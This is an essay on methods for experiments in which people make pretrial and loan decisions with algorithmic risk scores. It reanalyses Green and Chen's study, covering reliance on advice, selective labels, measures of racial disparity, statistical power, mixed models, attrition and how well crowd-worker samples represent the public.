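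The two losses call for different remedies. In an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely too much on an AI system. The reanalysis found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to be sceptical would not fix. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the algorithm was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and algorithms do better together.

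The framework also changes how to read Fogliato and colleagues' test of anchoring. They found about the same accuracy whether participants saw the algorithm's percentage at once or after making a first estimate, so neither order had a clear advantage. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the percentage at once. Since that group did no better despite its higher baseline, the participants who made their own estimate first came closer to what was possible. Their reliance on the algorithm was also nearer the ideal level, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

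In the earlier finding, people who answered before seeing the algorithm's percentage ended up closer to it. That is an improvement if people otherwise follow a more accurate algorithm too rarely, though it looks like a failure if the aim is to keep them independent.

The reanalysis is only suggestive. People who saw the percentage from the start never recorded their own opinion, so researchers have to infer what it would have been. The main version of the benchmark also assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the observed outcomes, which makes the benchmark too high when most cases are unique. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version supports their conclusions. They also acknowledge that modeling the decision as a choice between two answers fits poorly when people can choose a percentage in between.

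### Two people and an algorithm, judging separately

If people have trouble knowing when to follow advice, an agency could avoid asking them to make that judgment. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an algorithm judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the algorithm's answer breaks the tie.

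Using 10 existing datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake news, they calculated what this procedure would have produced for every possible pair of people. It beat giving people the algorithm's advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. On Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest data, the gain was 5.8 points, and the procedure needed a tiebreaker in 38% of cases. Most of that gain came from people who predicted poorly on their own. The gain was 11.5 points for the least accurate third and about 3 for the middle third. For the most accurate third it was 0.4, which could be chance.

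What happened in disagreements explains the overall result:

| When person and algorithm disagree | Person with advice is right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm correct | 34% | 71% |
| Algorithm wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the advice was correct. The tiebreaker endorsed far more of the algorithms' mistakes, but also far more of their correct answers, and the algorithms were right in 77% of cases. With less accurate algorithms, the additional mistakes could outweigh the additional correct answers.

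The comparison slightly favors the procedure, which uses an extra person in more than a third of the rearrest cases. A fairer comparison would be with a system that gives people advice and adds a second opinion whenever the first person overrules the algorithm. The answers in the rearrest data were also not entirely independent, because participants had seen the algorithm's percentages for earlier cases. The algorithm alone was right in 67% of those cases. If people with advice scored near the 57.6% that Fogliato and colleagues reported, adding 5.8 points would bring the procedure to about 63%, still below the algorithm.

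Even so, the result provides a harder benchmark for advice than unaided judgement. If an agency finds that its staff predict better with a score than without one, it still has not shown that using the score as advice is best.

Berger and colleagues graded yes-or-no predictions and counted every error equally. Their procedure can't make release decisions by itself, because an algorithm's estimate of a 45% risk can't be counted as a vote for or against release until someone sets a cut-off. Setting one means deciding how serious each kind of error is. An agency could use the procedure to make the prediction and leave the decision to a judge, but then the judge would again be receiving advice.

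### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Real court decisions are harder to grade than any of these predictions, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30. Of those released, 50 cause no trouble and 20 violate the terms of their release. The 50 good releases were correct decisions, but anywhere from none to all 30 of the jailed defendants might have violated if freed, so the judge's accuracy is somewhere between 50% and 80%. This is called the selective labels problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

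A researcher could fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record. But the judge may have jailed them because of something not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and then the assumption makes her look too harsh. Researchers who analyse experiments in real courts have to state such assumptions.

Green and Chen avoided the problem by using only defendants whom a real court had released. If courts have any skill at spotting risk, the defendants they detained would have violated the terms of release more often, and including them would have made participants' decisions to detain look less mistaken.

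The outcomes used to score accuracy are also rough stand-ins for what a judge cares about. The pretrial records count a missed court date and a new arrest as the same violation, although few people would consider them equally serious. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and some crimes lead to no arrest. Courts also release many defendants on conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring, which may affect whether they return to court. Participants could only release or detain.

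### What a racial gap can show

Measures of racial disparity raise the same difficulty, because each depends on an idea of what equal treatment means. Imagine a decision-maker who detains everyone with a risk above 50%, regardless of race, and who judges every risk correctly. Two groups of 100 defendants differ only in how many are high-risk:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 30% risk | 50 | 80 |
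| Defendants with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share detained | 50% | 20% |
| Share detained among those who would not violate | 36% | 13% |
| Share of detained who would not have violated | 40% | 40% |

The groups fare equally by the last measure, but by the one above it, harmless people in the first group are almost three times as likely to go to jail. Both figures are correct. The gap in detention rates shows which group is jailed more often, and the gap among harmless defendants shows which group's harmless members are more often jailed by mistake. Both gaps arose even though the decision-maker treated similar people alike.

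Researchers can detect unequal treatment only by comparing people with the same perceived risk or the same profile. That comparison can miss unfairness in the profile itself. If police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, comparing people with the same number of arrests hides part of that unfairness. Green and Chen argue that black Americans' higher measured risk reflects past and present oppression, so they worry about any tool that gives risk more weight in decisions, even if it treats people of equal risk the same.

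Random assignment can show whether seeing the score changed a gap between groups, but not whether the original gap was fair. The size of the change also depends on how researchers calculate it. Green and Chen report that the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points when participants saw the score. But their average detention rates were 47.7% for black and 38.7% for white defendants without the score, and 45.5% and 35.9% with it, so the gap between those averages grew only from 9.0 to 9.6 points. The increase is 1.6 points by the first calculation and 0.6 by the second, possibly because one averages over decisions and the other over defendants.

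### Whether researchers should grade these decisions at all

Some would say that researchers shouldn't try to score such decisions at all. Legislatures often deliberately leave officials to weigh liberty, safety and need, because they can't settle the balance in advance for every case. On this view, a researcher who decides how much each kind of error matters has taken over the official's job. Paying participants to follow the researcher's weights would make things worse, because it would test whether they can apply a formula and remove the judgement that the experiment was meant to study. Researchers should instead measure how an algorithm's prediction shifts decisions and let the public judge whether the shift is welcome.

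Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can establish an effect without a fully specified task, and that researchers may want to study the range of values people bring to a decision. They ask only that such researchers describe what people did without calling it bad. Most of Green and Chen's findings meet that condition. So does their objection that a score can change policy without public debate, because it would apply equally if the score made decisions more lenient.

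The argument against giving decisions a single grade is persuasive, but it doesn't justify reporting only how the tool shifts them. An agency deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know whether the shift is worth having. The way officials decided before they had the tool isn't automatically the right standard, since different officials may already have been applying very different cut-offs to similar people. Discretion also has limits. A legislature that leaves the balance to a judge doesn't allow her to weigh the same risk differently by race.

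Researchers can often produce useful results without deciding how much each kind of error matters. They can report each kind separately and say how heavily someone would have to weigh one against the other to prefer the decisions made with the score. If both kinds of error increase, as they seem to have done for loans, the official's right to choose the weights doesn't justify the result, because no choice of weights favours it. Where the answer does depend on the weights, Hullman and colleagues suggest first finding out how people in that setting value the possible outcomes, then giving those values to new participants and testing how well they act on them. For a public agency, the values could come from the legislature or from the people affected by the decisions.

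## How many participants and cases does a study need?

Whatever they measure, researchers have to judge whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would produce. In Green and Chen's pretrial setting, about 780 people made 30 decisions each, or about 23,400 in all. These decisions are much weaker evidence than one decision each from 23,400 people would be.

### Repeated answers from the same person

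If a strict participant has detained 25 of her first 29 defendants, she will probably detain the thirtieth too, so that decision adds little to what a researcher already knows. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with cat food. A tester records 56 meals eaten by seven cats, and the cats seem to prefer one recipe. Because each cat has its own appetite and tastes, the result is weaker evidence than the number of meals suggests.

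A study's cases are a sample, just as its participants are. Starr's 83 law students all sentenced the same two men. With thousands of students, she could have measured the score's effect on those two sentences very precisely, but she still wouldn't have known whether the effect was similar for other offenders. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists often ignore one of their two samples and so report effects that may disappear with new people or new materials.

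The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people, so it measures how alike one person's answers are. At 0, a participant's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and at 1, a participant's 30 answers give no more information than a single answer.

Green and Chen's regression can be used to make an estimate. On the log-odds scale, participants' strictness had a standard deviation of 1.03 (a variance of 1.06), and defendants with the same perceived risk differed by a standard deviation of 0.90 (a variance of 0.81). A logistic regression also assumes a variance of 3.29 (π² ÷ 3) for everything else that affects a single decision.

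intraclass correlation = 1.06 ÷ (1.06 + 0.81 + 3.29) = 0.21

The design effect is the number by which to divide the answers to allow for this resemblance:

design effect = 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.21 = about 7

So 30 decisions by one person give about as much information about a group's average severity as four independent decisions. Asking for more would add little, since 60 decisions would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five.

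### The smallest effect a study can find

Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. For the average detention rate, the calculation is:

1. About 390 deciders per group made 11,700 decisions, which are worth about 1,680 independent ones after dividing by the design effect.
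2. With detention rates near 43%, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,680), or 1.7 percentage points.
3. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.8 points.

Green and Chen report a fall from 44.5% to 42.1%, which is half that size. If the true effect were 2.4 points, an experiment like theirs would detect it less than a third of the time. Their data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 1 point.

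This calculation is approximate because it applies a correlation from the log-odds scale to a difference in percentage points. The correlation between participants' yes-or-no answers would be nearer 0.13, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 4 points. The calculation also assumes that the score affects all defendants equally. If it doesn't, the minimum detectable effect would be larger. With either correction, 2.4 points is too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

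### Why the reported p-value is so small

Green and Chen nevertheless report a p-value below 0.001 for the 2.4-point fall. They apparently compared two detention rates for each defendant and treated the 300 defendants as the sample. When a test compares pairs of measurements, the test statistic is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. Their effect size was 0.21, so the statistic would be 0.21 × √300, or 3.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. The same calculation closely reproduces their p-values for the 189 black and 111 white defendants.

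Such a test shows that the same participants would probably have produced a similar fall with other defendants, but not that other participants would have. If the group without the score happened to include stricter people, its detention rates would be higher for defendants in general, and in the test this would look like an effect of the score. The test implies a standard error of 0.66 points, almost exactly the same as if all 23,400 decisions were treated as independent.

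Green and Chen's p-values for wrongful detentions also match a test that treats every decision as independent. With a design effect of 7, chance could explain the 2.5-point fall in that error as well. This casts doubt on one of their reasons for arguing that the score did not simply add noise to decisions, which was that detention fell by more than chance would explain.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

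The regression behind their main conclusion does allow for strict and lenient participants. It is a mixed model, which estimates both the effects that participants share and how much individual people and cases vary. A random intercept lets one participant be more likely than another to detain someone at every level of risk. A random slope lets participants differ in how strongly they respond to risk, since one person may release almost everyone whatever the risk while another relies on risk almost entirely.

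In the pretrial setting, Green and Chen found that detention rose more steeply with perceived risk among people who saw the score. If this slope varies between individuals, it may be steeper in one group simply because of who was assigned to it. Their model does not account for that possibility because it includes random intercepts but no random slopes.

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments in which one factor varied between people and another varied within each person. When the two factors did not interact, models with only random intercepts wrongly found an interaction more often as the number of answers per person increased, in 17% of datasets with four answers per person in each condition and 40% of those with sixteen. Models with the random slope did so in about 6% of datasets, close to the intended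 rate of 5%.

A rough check suggests that this flaw did not create the pretrial result. Green and Chen's interaction is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.03. If participants' slopes had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is half the average slope without the score, then with 390 people in each group this would add a chance error of 0.3 × √(2 ÷ 390), or about 0.02. Combining the two errors gives √(0.03² + 0.02²), or about 0.04, and the interaction is roughly seven times as large. Chance would become a plausible explanation only if the standard deviation were about 1.9, in which case more than a third of participants would be less likely to detain someone as perceived risk rose.

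The loan result is more sensitive to an underestimated standard error. The shift towards rejection is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.22, so it would stop being statistically significant if the true standard error were about 1.7 times as large.

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random slope that the design allows, but Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the resulting models can be too complex for the data, so that the software fails to find a solution. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) add in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that unnecessary slopes reduce power. This dispute has little bearing on the slope that lets participants differ in their response to risk, because the pretrial claim is about that response. In Barr's simulations, including the one slope that mattered was enough to control false alarms.

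### More people, or more cases?

The design effect also shows how to spend a fixed budget. The first three rows below all involve 11,700 decisions per group.

| Deciders per group | Decisions each | Smallest detectable shift in detention |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 30 | 4.8 points |
| 780 | 15 | 3.6 points |
| 1,170 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 390 | 60 | 4.7 points |
| 1,550 | 30 | 2.4 points |

Recruiting more people helps far more than asking the same people for more decisions. But every new participant must read the tutorial and be paid the base fee, so a design with ten decisions per person may cost more than it appears from the table. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) examine this trade-off in psychology and neuroscience in *Power Contours*. They find that extra answers per person are most useful when each person's answers vary a lot compared with the differences between people.

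Asking each person for more decisions is different from adding new cases to the study. Judd and colleagues show that if the number of cases stays fixed, recruiting more participants often raises power only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. In one field they cite, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 cases or other targets to judge. They advise enlarging whichever sample varies more or, if the two vary about equally, usually the smaller one. Giving different participants different cases also helps, because it increases the number of cases without giving anyone more work.

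Green and Chen's experiment drew each participant's 30 defendants from a pool of 300. One group of participants saw a risk score and the other didn't, and both groups judged every defendant. A defendant who looked especially dangerous therefore raised detention in both groups and had little effect on the difference between them. A strict participant raised detention in only one group, so the experiment needed more people to measure the average effect of the score. It would have needed more cases to show that the score affects some kinds of defendant differently from others.

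Researchers could also reduce the effect of differences in strictness without recruiting more participants. They could have everyone judge ten defendants without a score, then show scores to a random half of participants for the remaining twenty. They could use the first ten decisions, made before anyone had seen a score, to estimate each participant's strictness and adjust for it in the analysis. On the same assumptions as before, the smallest detectable shift would fall from 4.8 points to about 3.1.

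### Dividing people between predictions and decisions

Green and Chen assigned three quarters of participants to make decisions because their analysis needed more decisions than predictions. As a result, they estimated each defendant's perceived risk by averaging only about 18 predictions. An equal split would have doubled that number and cut the standard error of each average from 5.2 points to 3.7, making the regression less sensitive to noise. But it would have left only 260 participants making decisions in each group and raised the smallest detectable shift in detention to 5.9 points.

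Using 150 defendants instead of 300 would also have doubled the number of predictions for each defendant, with the same number of participants. But the results would then have depended on a narrower sample of defendants. In this design, adding cases does not always improve the study, because each case then gets fewer predictions.

The regression also treats the average predictions as exact. If one group of predictors happened to be pessimistic, all its averages would be too high, and the standard errors would not reflect this. Researchers could account for this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original participants, both predictors and deciders, and redoing the entire analysis each time. The same procedure would give a more accurate margin of error for the simulated effects on racial gaps and loan rejections.

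### Why racial gaps need larger samples

To test whether a score widens a racial gap, researchers must compare its effect on black defendants with its effect on white defendants. If each group makes up half the sample, each effect has a standard error √2 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore requires four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect itself.

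In Green and Chen's experiment, detention fell by 2.8 points for white defendants and 2.2 points for black defendants, a difference of 0.6. Their effect sizes imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.8 points, which give a standard error of 1.4 for the difference. The smallest detectable change in the gap is therefore about 3.8 points, even without allowing for differences between participants. Both the 0.6 and the 1.6 that Green and Chen report by another calculation are far below that.

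Their simulated increase of 1.9 points is also too small for the experiment to have detected directly. Its low p-value reflects only the random draws within the simulation.

### Planning the analysis in advance

Judd and colleagues provide an online calculator for simpler designs, but an experiment that combines predictions from some people with decisions from others needs its own simulation. Before collecting data, researchers can simulate participants and cases that differ by realistic amounts, then generate answers that include an effect of the size they care about. They then run the planned analysis on, say, 1,000 simulated experiments and count how often it finds the effect. Repeating this with no effect shows how often the analysis gives a false alarm. Researchers can use a pilot to estimate how much participants and cases differ.

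Researchers can also preregister the study by publishing a dated plan of their hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis before they see the results. Barr and colleagues stress that when researchers are testing a hypothesis, the data should influence their choice of analysis as little as possible. Otherwise they may try several reasonable analyses and report the one that worked, perhaps without realizing it.

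Green and Chen mention neither a preregistration nor a power calculation. They would have counted either of two results as support for their hypothesis: a steeper response to risk, as in the pretrial setting, or more severity at every level of risk, as in the loan setting. Both results are too many standard errors from zero for this flexibility alone to explain them. But readers can't tell whether Green and Chen expected the settings to differ, and their explanation for the difference came after the results.

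### Repeating the pilot

Green and Chen ran their pilot twice, with 240 participants in December 2019 and 250 in May 2020. Predictions and detention rates for individual defendants matched closely between the two trials, and average scores for prediction accuracy were almost identical, at 0.751 and 0.753. In the second trial, participants responded slightly less to defendants' earlier missed court dates and convictions. The regression of decisions on perceived risk showed no clear change.

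This is good evidence that careless or random answers did not dominate the data, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the score. Defendants differ so much that their detention rates would correlate strongly across the two trials even if the score had no effect. The correlation between the changes the score caused in each trial would be more relevant, but Green and Chen don't report it.

The two trials showed no clear difference in the score's effect, but they may have been too small to detect one. They produced 8,070 decisions in total. If each person made 30, as in the main experiment, only about 67 people per trial decided with the score and 67 without it. Under the same approximations as before, the comparison could not reliably detect a change of less than about 16 points in the score's average effect on detention.

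Both trials also used the same 100 defendants. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new materials, and often more of them, as well as new people, in case the first result depended on something peculiar to the original materials. Green and Chen could have done this easily, since they had data on thousands of other defendants.

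## Whom do online platforms supply, and how well do they represent the public?

Crowd workers choose whether to join a platform and which tasks to take, and researchers then drop some of them for careless or incomplete work. If the people who remain respond to a risk score differently from the rest of the public, a larger sample will reduce chance error but won't correct for that difference.

### From the advertisement to the final sample

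Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their tasks from a list. Thompson and Pickett (2019), in *Are Relational Inferences from Crowdsourced and Opt-in Samples Generalizable*, note that the choice may depend on the pay, the timing, the topic, the stated length and the researcher's reputation. They also cite an estimate that the pool is effectively only about 7,300 workers. The 2,685 people whom Green and Chen recruited in 2020 would be more than a third of a pool that size. The same workers may therefore take part in several experiments, which makes the platform's studies less independent of each other than they appear.

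Green and Chen accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 75%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted at least three quarters of their work. Participants read the tutorial and then had to answer several comprehension questions. Green and Chen excluded anyone who needed more than four attempts or who failed either of two attention checks, which are questions that test whether people are reading. The experiment lost 20% of its recruits to these exclusions and to people not finishing, which left 2,140 participants.

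Such exclusions are common. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of 139 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2019 used attention checks to exclude people. The losses depend heavily on the check. The psychologist Todd Gureckis writes in *Mechanical Turk* that about 16% of the 300 participants in one of his studies needed an unusual number of attempts to understand the instructions. In another, he and his colleagues excluded nearly 40% for missing easy questions about physical objects. Fogliato and colleagues lost more than 60% of the people who tried their survey.

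The table compares Green and Chen's final samples with American adults. The population figures for sex, race and age come from the 2010 Census and the American Community Survey, as listed in *Perceived impact of information signals on opinions about gluten-free diets*, a 2019 consumer survey. The share with a degree is based on the Census Bureau's figures for people aged 25 and over in 2020.

| | Pretrial participants | Loan participants | US adults |
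|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 59.8% | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| White | 71.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Aged 34 or under | 53.5% | 51.8% | 27.4% |
| College degree | 82.5% | 81.9% | under 40% |

Some of the population figures are old, so small differences between participants and the public mean little, but the gaps in age and education are far too wide for outdated figures to explain. Only about 4% of participants were 60 or older, whereas 39% of American adults were over 54.

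When Green and Chen repeated their pilot in May 2020, just before the main experiment, 70.2% of the 250 participants reported a college degree, compared with 82% in the main experiment. Chance can hardly explain such a difference on the same platform in the same month. A different mix of workers may have taken the longer-running task, or some may have overstated their education. Researchers can't assume that two samples from the same platform are alike.

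### Losing people after assignment

Dropping careless participants makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it can undo the benefit of random assignment. If researchers remove different kinds of people from each group, a difference in the groups' decisions may come from who remained rather than from the score.

Green and Chen assigned people to groups before the tutorial. The treatment group's tutorial included extra material on what the algorithm predicted, its training data and its accuracy. If some of the comprehension questions covered this material, the treatment group had a harder test to pass.

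A made-up example shows how this could create an effect from nothing. Suppose each group starts with 400 careful participants, who detain 40% of defendants, and 100 careless ones, who detain 60%. The score affects nobody. The treatment group's harder test removes most of its careless members:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate of everyone assigned | 44% | 44% |
| Careless participants removed | 20 | 80 |
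| Detention rate of those who remain | 43.3% | 41.0% |

In this example, the score now appears to lower detention by more than 2 points, even though only 10% of participants are lost. That is almost as much as the 2.4-point fall that Green and Chen report, and they lost 20%. Their main account of the experiment combines the losses from all groups into one total, so readers can't tell whether the groups lost similar people.

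Uneven losses could also make participants who saw the score look more sensitive to risk. If careless people detain at random, removing more of them from the treatment group would make its average response to risk steeper, by about 14% in the example. The slope in Green and Chen's pretrial regression rose by 45%, so losses would have to be much more uneven than in the example to explain that increase.

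The checks can also cause a problem when a design uses one group's predictions to interpret another group's decisions. Participants who made predictions had a different task to understand, with more cases and a bonus, so the checks may have removed different people from the prediction groups than from the decision groups. If so, the average predictions would describe the decision groups' perceptions less well.

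People who quit an experiment partway through cause the same problem as people whom researchers exclude. Thompson and Pickett cite Zhou and Fishbach, who found that selective dropout had led to several false conclusions in Mechanical Turk experiments, some of them nonsensical.

The simplest protection is to finish all screening before assignment. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, a survey of 9,030 American adults, began with two attention checks and let only people who passed both continue. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) proposes keeping everyone, but having them read a short passage about a policy and answer factual questions on it before the experiment begins. Researchers can then compare the treatment's effect among attentive and inattentive people, because the treatment can't have influenced a score recorded before it.

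In a risk-score experiment, everyone could take the same tutorial and test before the computer assigns them to a group. The treatment group would then read about the algorithm without having to pass a quiz on it. Researchers would know less about whether people had understood the algorithm, but officials often use such tools without passing a quiz either.

Researchers should also report how many people each group lost and at what stage, and analyse everyone they assigned, including those who failed later checks. This is easy for people who made decisions but failed a check. People who quit leave no decisions to analyse, but researchers can calculate the largest and smallest effects possible given the missing decisions. If each of Green and Chen's pretrial decision groups had lost 20% of its members, and nobody knew how those people would have decided, the score's effect on detention could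 be anything from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 18. The missing decisions are unlikely to be so extreme in practice, but the range is wide enough that it is better to prevent losses than to correct for them afterwards.

### Looking like the public and responding like it

Even a sample that loses no participants after assignment may differ from the public, which can bias some estimates but not others. Suppose graduates detain 35% of defendants without seeing a score, other people detain 50%, and seeing the score raises both rates by 3 percentage points. A sample with too many graduates will underestimate how often the public would detain defendants, but it will measure the effect of the score correctly.

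Suppose instead that the score adds 1 point for graduates and 6 for everyone else. If 40% of the public are graduates, the average effect in the public is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 points. In a sample with 82% graduates, it is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 6 = 1.9 points. The experiment would measure less than half the true effect, however many people took part.

In Simon and Mahan's experiment on juries, students convicted far less often than jurors, but asking for a probability of guilt before the verdict lowered convictions by a similar amount in both groups. Both groups were small.

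Coppock (2019) argues in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* that when the treatment, setting and measured outcome stay the same, a result carries over from one group of people to another unless the treatment affects them differently. To dismiss an experiment because crowd workers differ from the public, a critic therefore has to explain why those differences would change the effect.

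### What happened when researchers changed the sample

Coppock tested this by repeating 12 published political experiments on Mechanical Turk. The originals used probability samples, in which researchers select people at random from a defined population, usually all American adults. Most were designed to change people's opinions on issues such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty by giving them information or framing the issue in a certain way.

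These experiments yielded 40 pairs of effects, and the original effects had a correlation of 0.85 with those on Mechanical Turk. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original experiments, 18 were significant again, all in the same direction. Eleven of the other 15 were again not significant. Coppock also repeated three of the experiments on new probability samples, and those effects had a correlation of 0.96 with the ones on Mechanical Turk.

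Coppock's high correlation is impressive for the kind of experiment he studied, but it doesn't mean the effects were the same size. If every effect on Mechanical Turk were half as large as the original, the correlation could still be perfect. Coppock also compared only overall averages and didn't check whether differences between groups of people carried over. Green and Chen's claims about racial disparity depend on such details.

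Coppock's explanation is that these treatments affect most people in much the same way. If a treatment moves everyone's answers by the same amount, then subtracting the average effect should leave the treatment and control groups with matching distributions of answers. He tested this, and on Mechanical Turk, 8 of the 40 comparisons showed a clear mismatch, even after he adjusted for the number of tests.

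The other 32 are weaker evidence of uniform effects than they first appeared. Coppock originally estimated that the test had an 80% chance of detecting effects that varied between people by 0.2 standard deviations, but corrected this to about 60% in *Errata*. For variation half as large, he lowered the estimate from 60% to roughly 15%. The average effect in these experiments was about 0.2 standard deviations, so the test would often miss variation as large as the average effect.

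Later work supports the general finding but gives more reason to doubt the sizes of the effects. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) analysed 27 experiments with more than 100,000 responses and again found close agreement between convenience samples and national ones. During the first months of the pandemic, Peyton (2020) used Lucid, a marketplace that connects researchers with survey panels, to repeat earlier experiments. The effects were in the same direction as before but smaller.

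One likely reason is inattention, since a person who doesn't read the treatment can't respond to it. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite a study which found that new workers joined Mechanical Turk in March 2020, making samples less attentive but more like the public. Green and Chen recruited two months later, and their repeated pilot was too small to rule out a weaker effect of the score.

*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) compared nine sources of participants, with 13,053 people in total. Samples from sources that filled demographic quotas resembled the public more closely, even on attitudes that had no quota, but their participants often answered less carefully. Two attention checks early in the survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

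According to a summary of the nine-sample study, people in one experiment answered a question about public spending on either "welfare" or "the poor". The wording changed answers on every platform, but differences in its effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples. In a second experiment, on choices between risky options, the effect was similar on every platform and did not vary with demographics.

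Those two experiments suggest that a risk score may shift most people's estimates by a similar amount, just as rewording a gamble seems to affect most people similarly. Weighing a defendant's liberty against public safety involves politics and race, so groups may do it differently, as they do when responding to the word "welfare".

Claims that one platform is better than another also need some caution. Prolific funded two studies that rated its participants above those of its rivals, and CloudResearch sponsored a study that favoured its own service (O'Connel et al., 2025).

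### Where crowd workers may respond differently

Research on attitudes to crime gives one reason to doubt that a score would affect crowd workers and the public equally. Thompson and Pickett compared how characteristics such as race and politics were related to four attitudes about criminal justice in five online samples and in the General Social Survey, a long-running probability survey of Americans. The relationships were usually in the same direction in both, but 54% of the online estimates fell outside the survey's 95% confidence intervals.

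The 54% figure overstates the disagreement, because online estimates also contain chance error. But if two equally precise surveys measured the same relationship, one estimate would fall outside the other's interval only about 17% of the time. *Advantages of Matched Over Unmatched Opt-in Samples for Studying Criminal Justice Attitudes* (Graham, Pickett and Cullen, 2020) used a stricter comparison that allows for error in both surveys. Fewer than 10% of estimates from a YouGov sample that the company had matched to the population differed significantly from the General Social Survey. Estimates from Mechanical Turk were about three times as likely to differ.

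Neither study tested a treatment, so they don't show that a risk score would affect crowd workers differently from the public. They do suggest that white conservatives on Mechanical Turk may think about punishment differently from white conservatives elsewhere. If so, adjusting a sample to match the public's race and politics won't make its decisions match the public's.

Experience of the justice system could matter for similar reasons. Someone who has missed a court date because of a work shift may see a defendant's earlier missed date as a sign of a difficult life, while someone who has been robbed may see it as a warning. A risk score counts the missed date the same way whoever is reading it, and either person might resist the score. Green and Chen's participants rated their familiarity with criminal justice at 5.1 out of 7 on average, but such a rating can't distinguish former defendants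 from people who know the system only from television.

Participants also rated their familiarity with machine learning at between 4.7 and 4.8 out of 7, which seems high for the general public. They work online, and many have probably labelled data for the kinds of systems they judge in the experiment. People who know how such models are built might trust a score more or look harder for its faults, so the direction of the resulting error is unclear. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* found that respondents from Prolific and the polling company Ipsos answered some questions about AI differently, even after both samples were weighted to match the census.

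### Quotas, weights and random selection

Researchers can set quotas, for example by closing a survey to graduates once it has enough of them. Quotas ensure that the sample includes each group, but its members have still chosen to take surveys for money. In the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) quoted guidance from the main American association of pollsters that researchers should avoid claims of "representativeness" for such samples.

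Weighting corrects the proportions afterwards by counting some people's answers more heavily. To make a sample with 82% graduates match a public with 40%, a researcher would count each graduate as 0.40 ÷ 0.82, or about half a person, and everyone else as 0.60 ÷ 0.18, or 3.3 people. In the earlier example, where the score added 1 point for graduates and 6 for others, these weights would give the true average of 4 points.

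These weights reduce precision because a small number of people determine most of the result. The 780 participants in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment would provide only about as much precision as 355 unweighted participants. The smallest shift in detention that the experiment could reliably detect would rise from 4.8 points to about 7. Weighting by age would be even harder, since only about 28 of the 780 were 60 or older.

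Weights also correct only for differences that researchers have measured. If the non-graduates on Mechanical Turk are unusually good with numbers, counting each of them three times will still overstate how good non-graduates are with numbers. *Should samples be weighted to decrease selection bias in online surveys* cites studies in which demographic weighting reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others. According to the nine-sample study's summary, weighting recovered the average effects of its two experiments, but not how those effects varied between groups.

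Probability panels recruit people at random instead of waiting for them to sign up, though people can still refuse to join. The company GfK, for example, chose American households at random and gave internet access and devices to those without them, according to *Wasted Food*, a survey that used its panel. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* found this for estimates of what the public is like, not for estimates of an experiment's effects.

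Probability panels cost more, especially for researchers who need many people from a small group. A sensible compromise would be to run the full experiment on a cheap platform and repeat its main comparison on a probability panel. If the effects agreed, researchers could have more confidence in the detailed results from the larger platform sample. If they didn't, that would show that the score's effect depends on who sees it.

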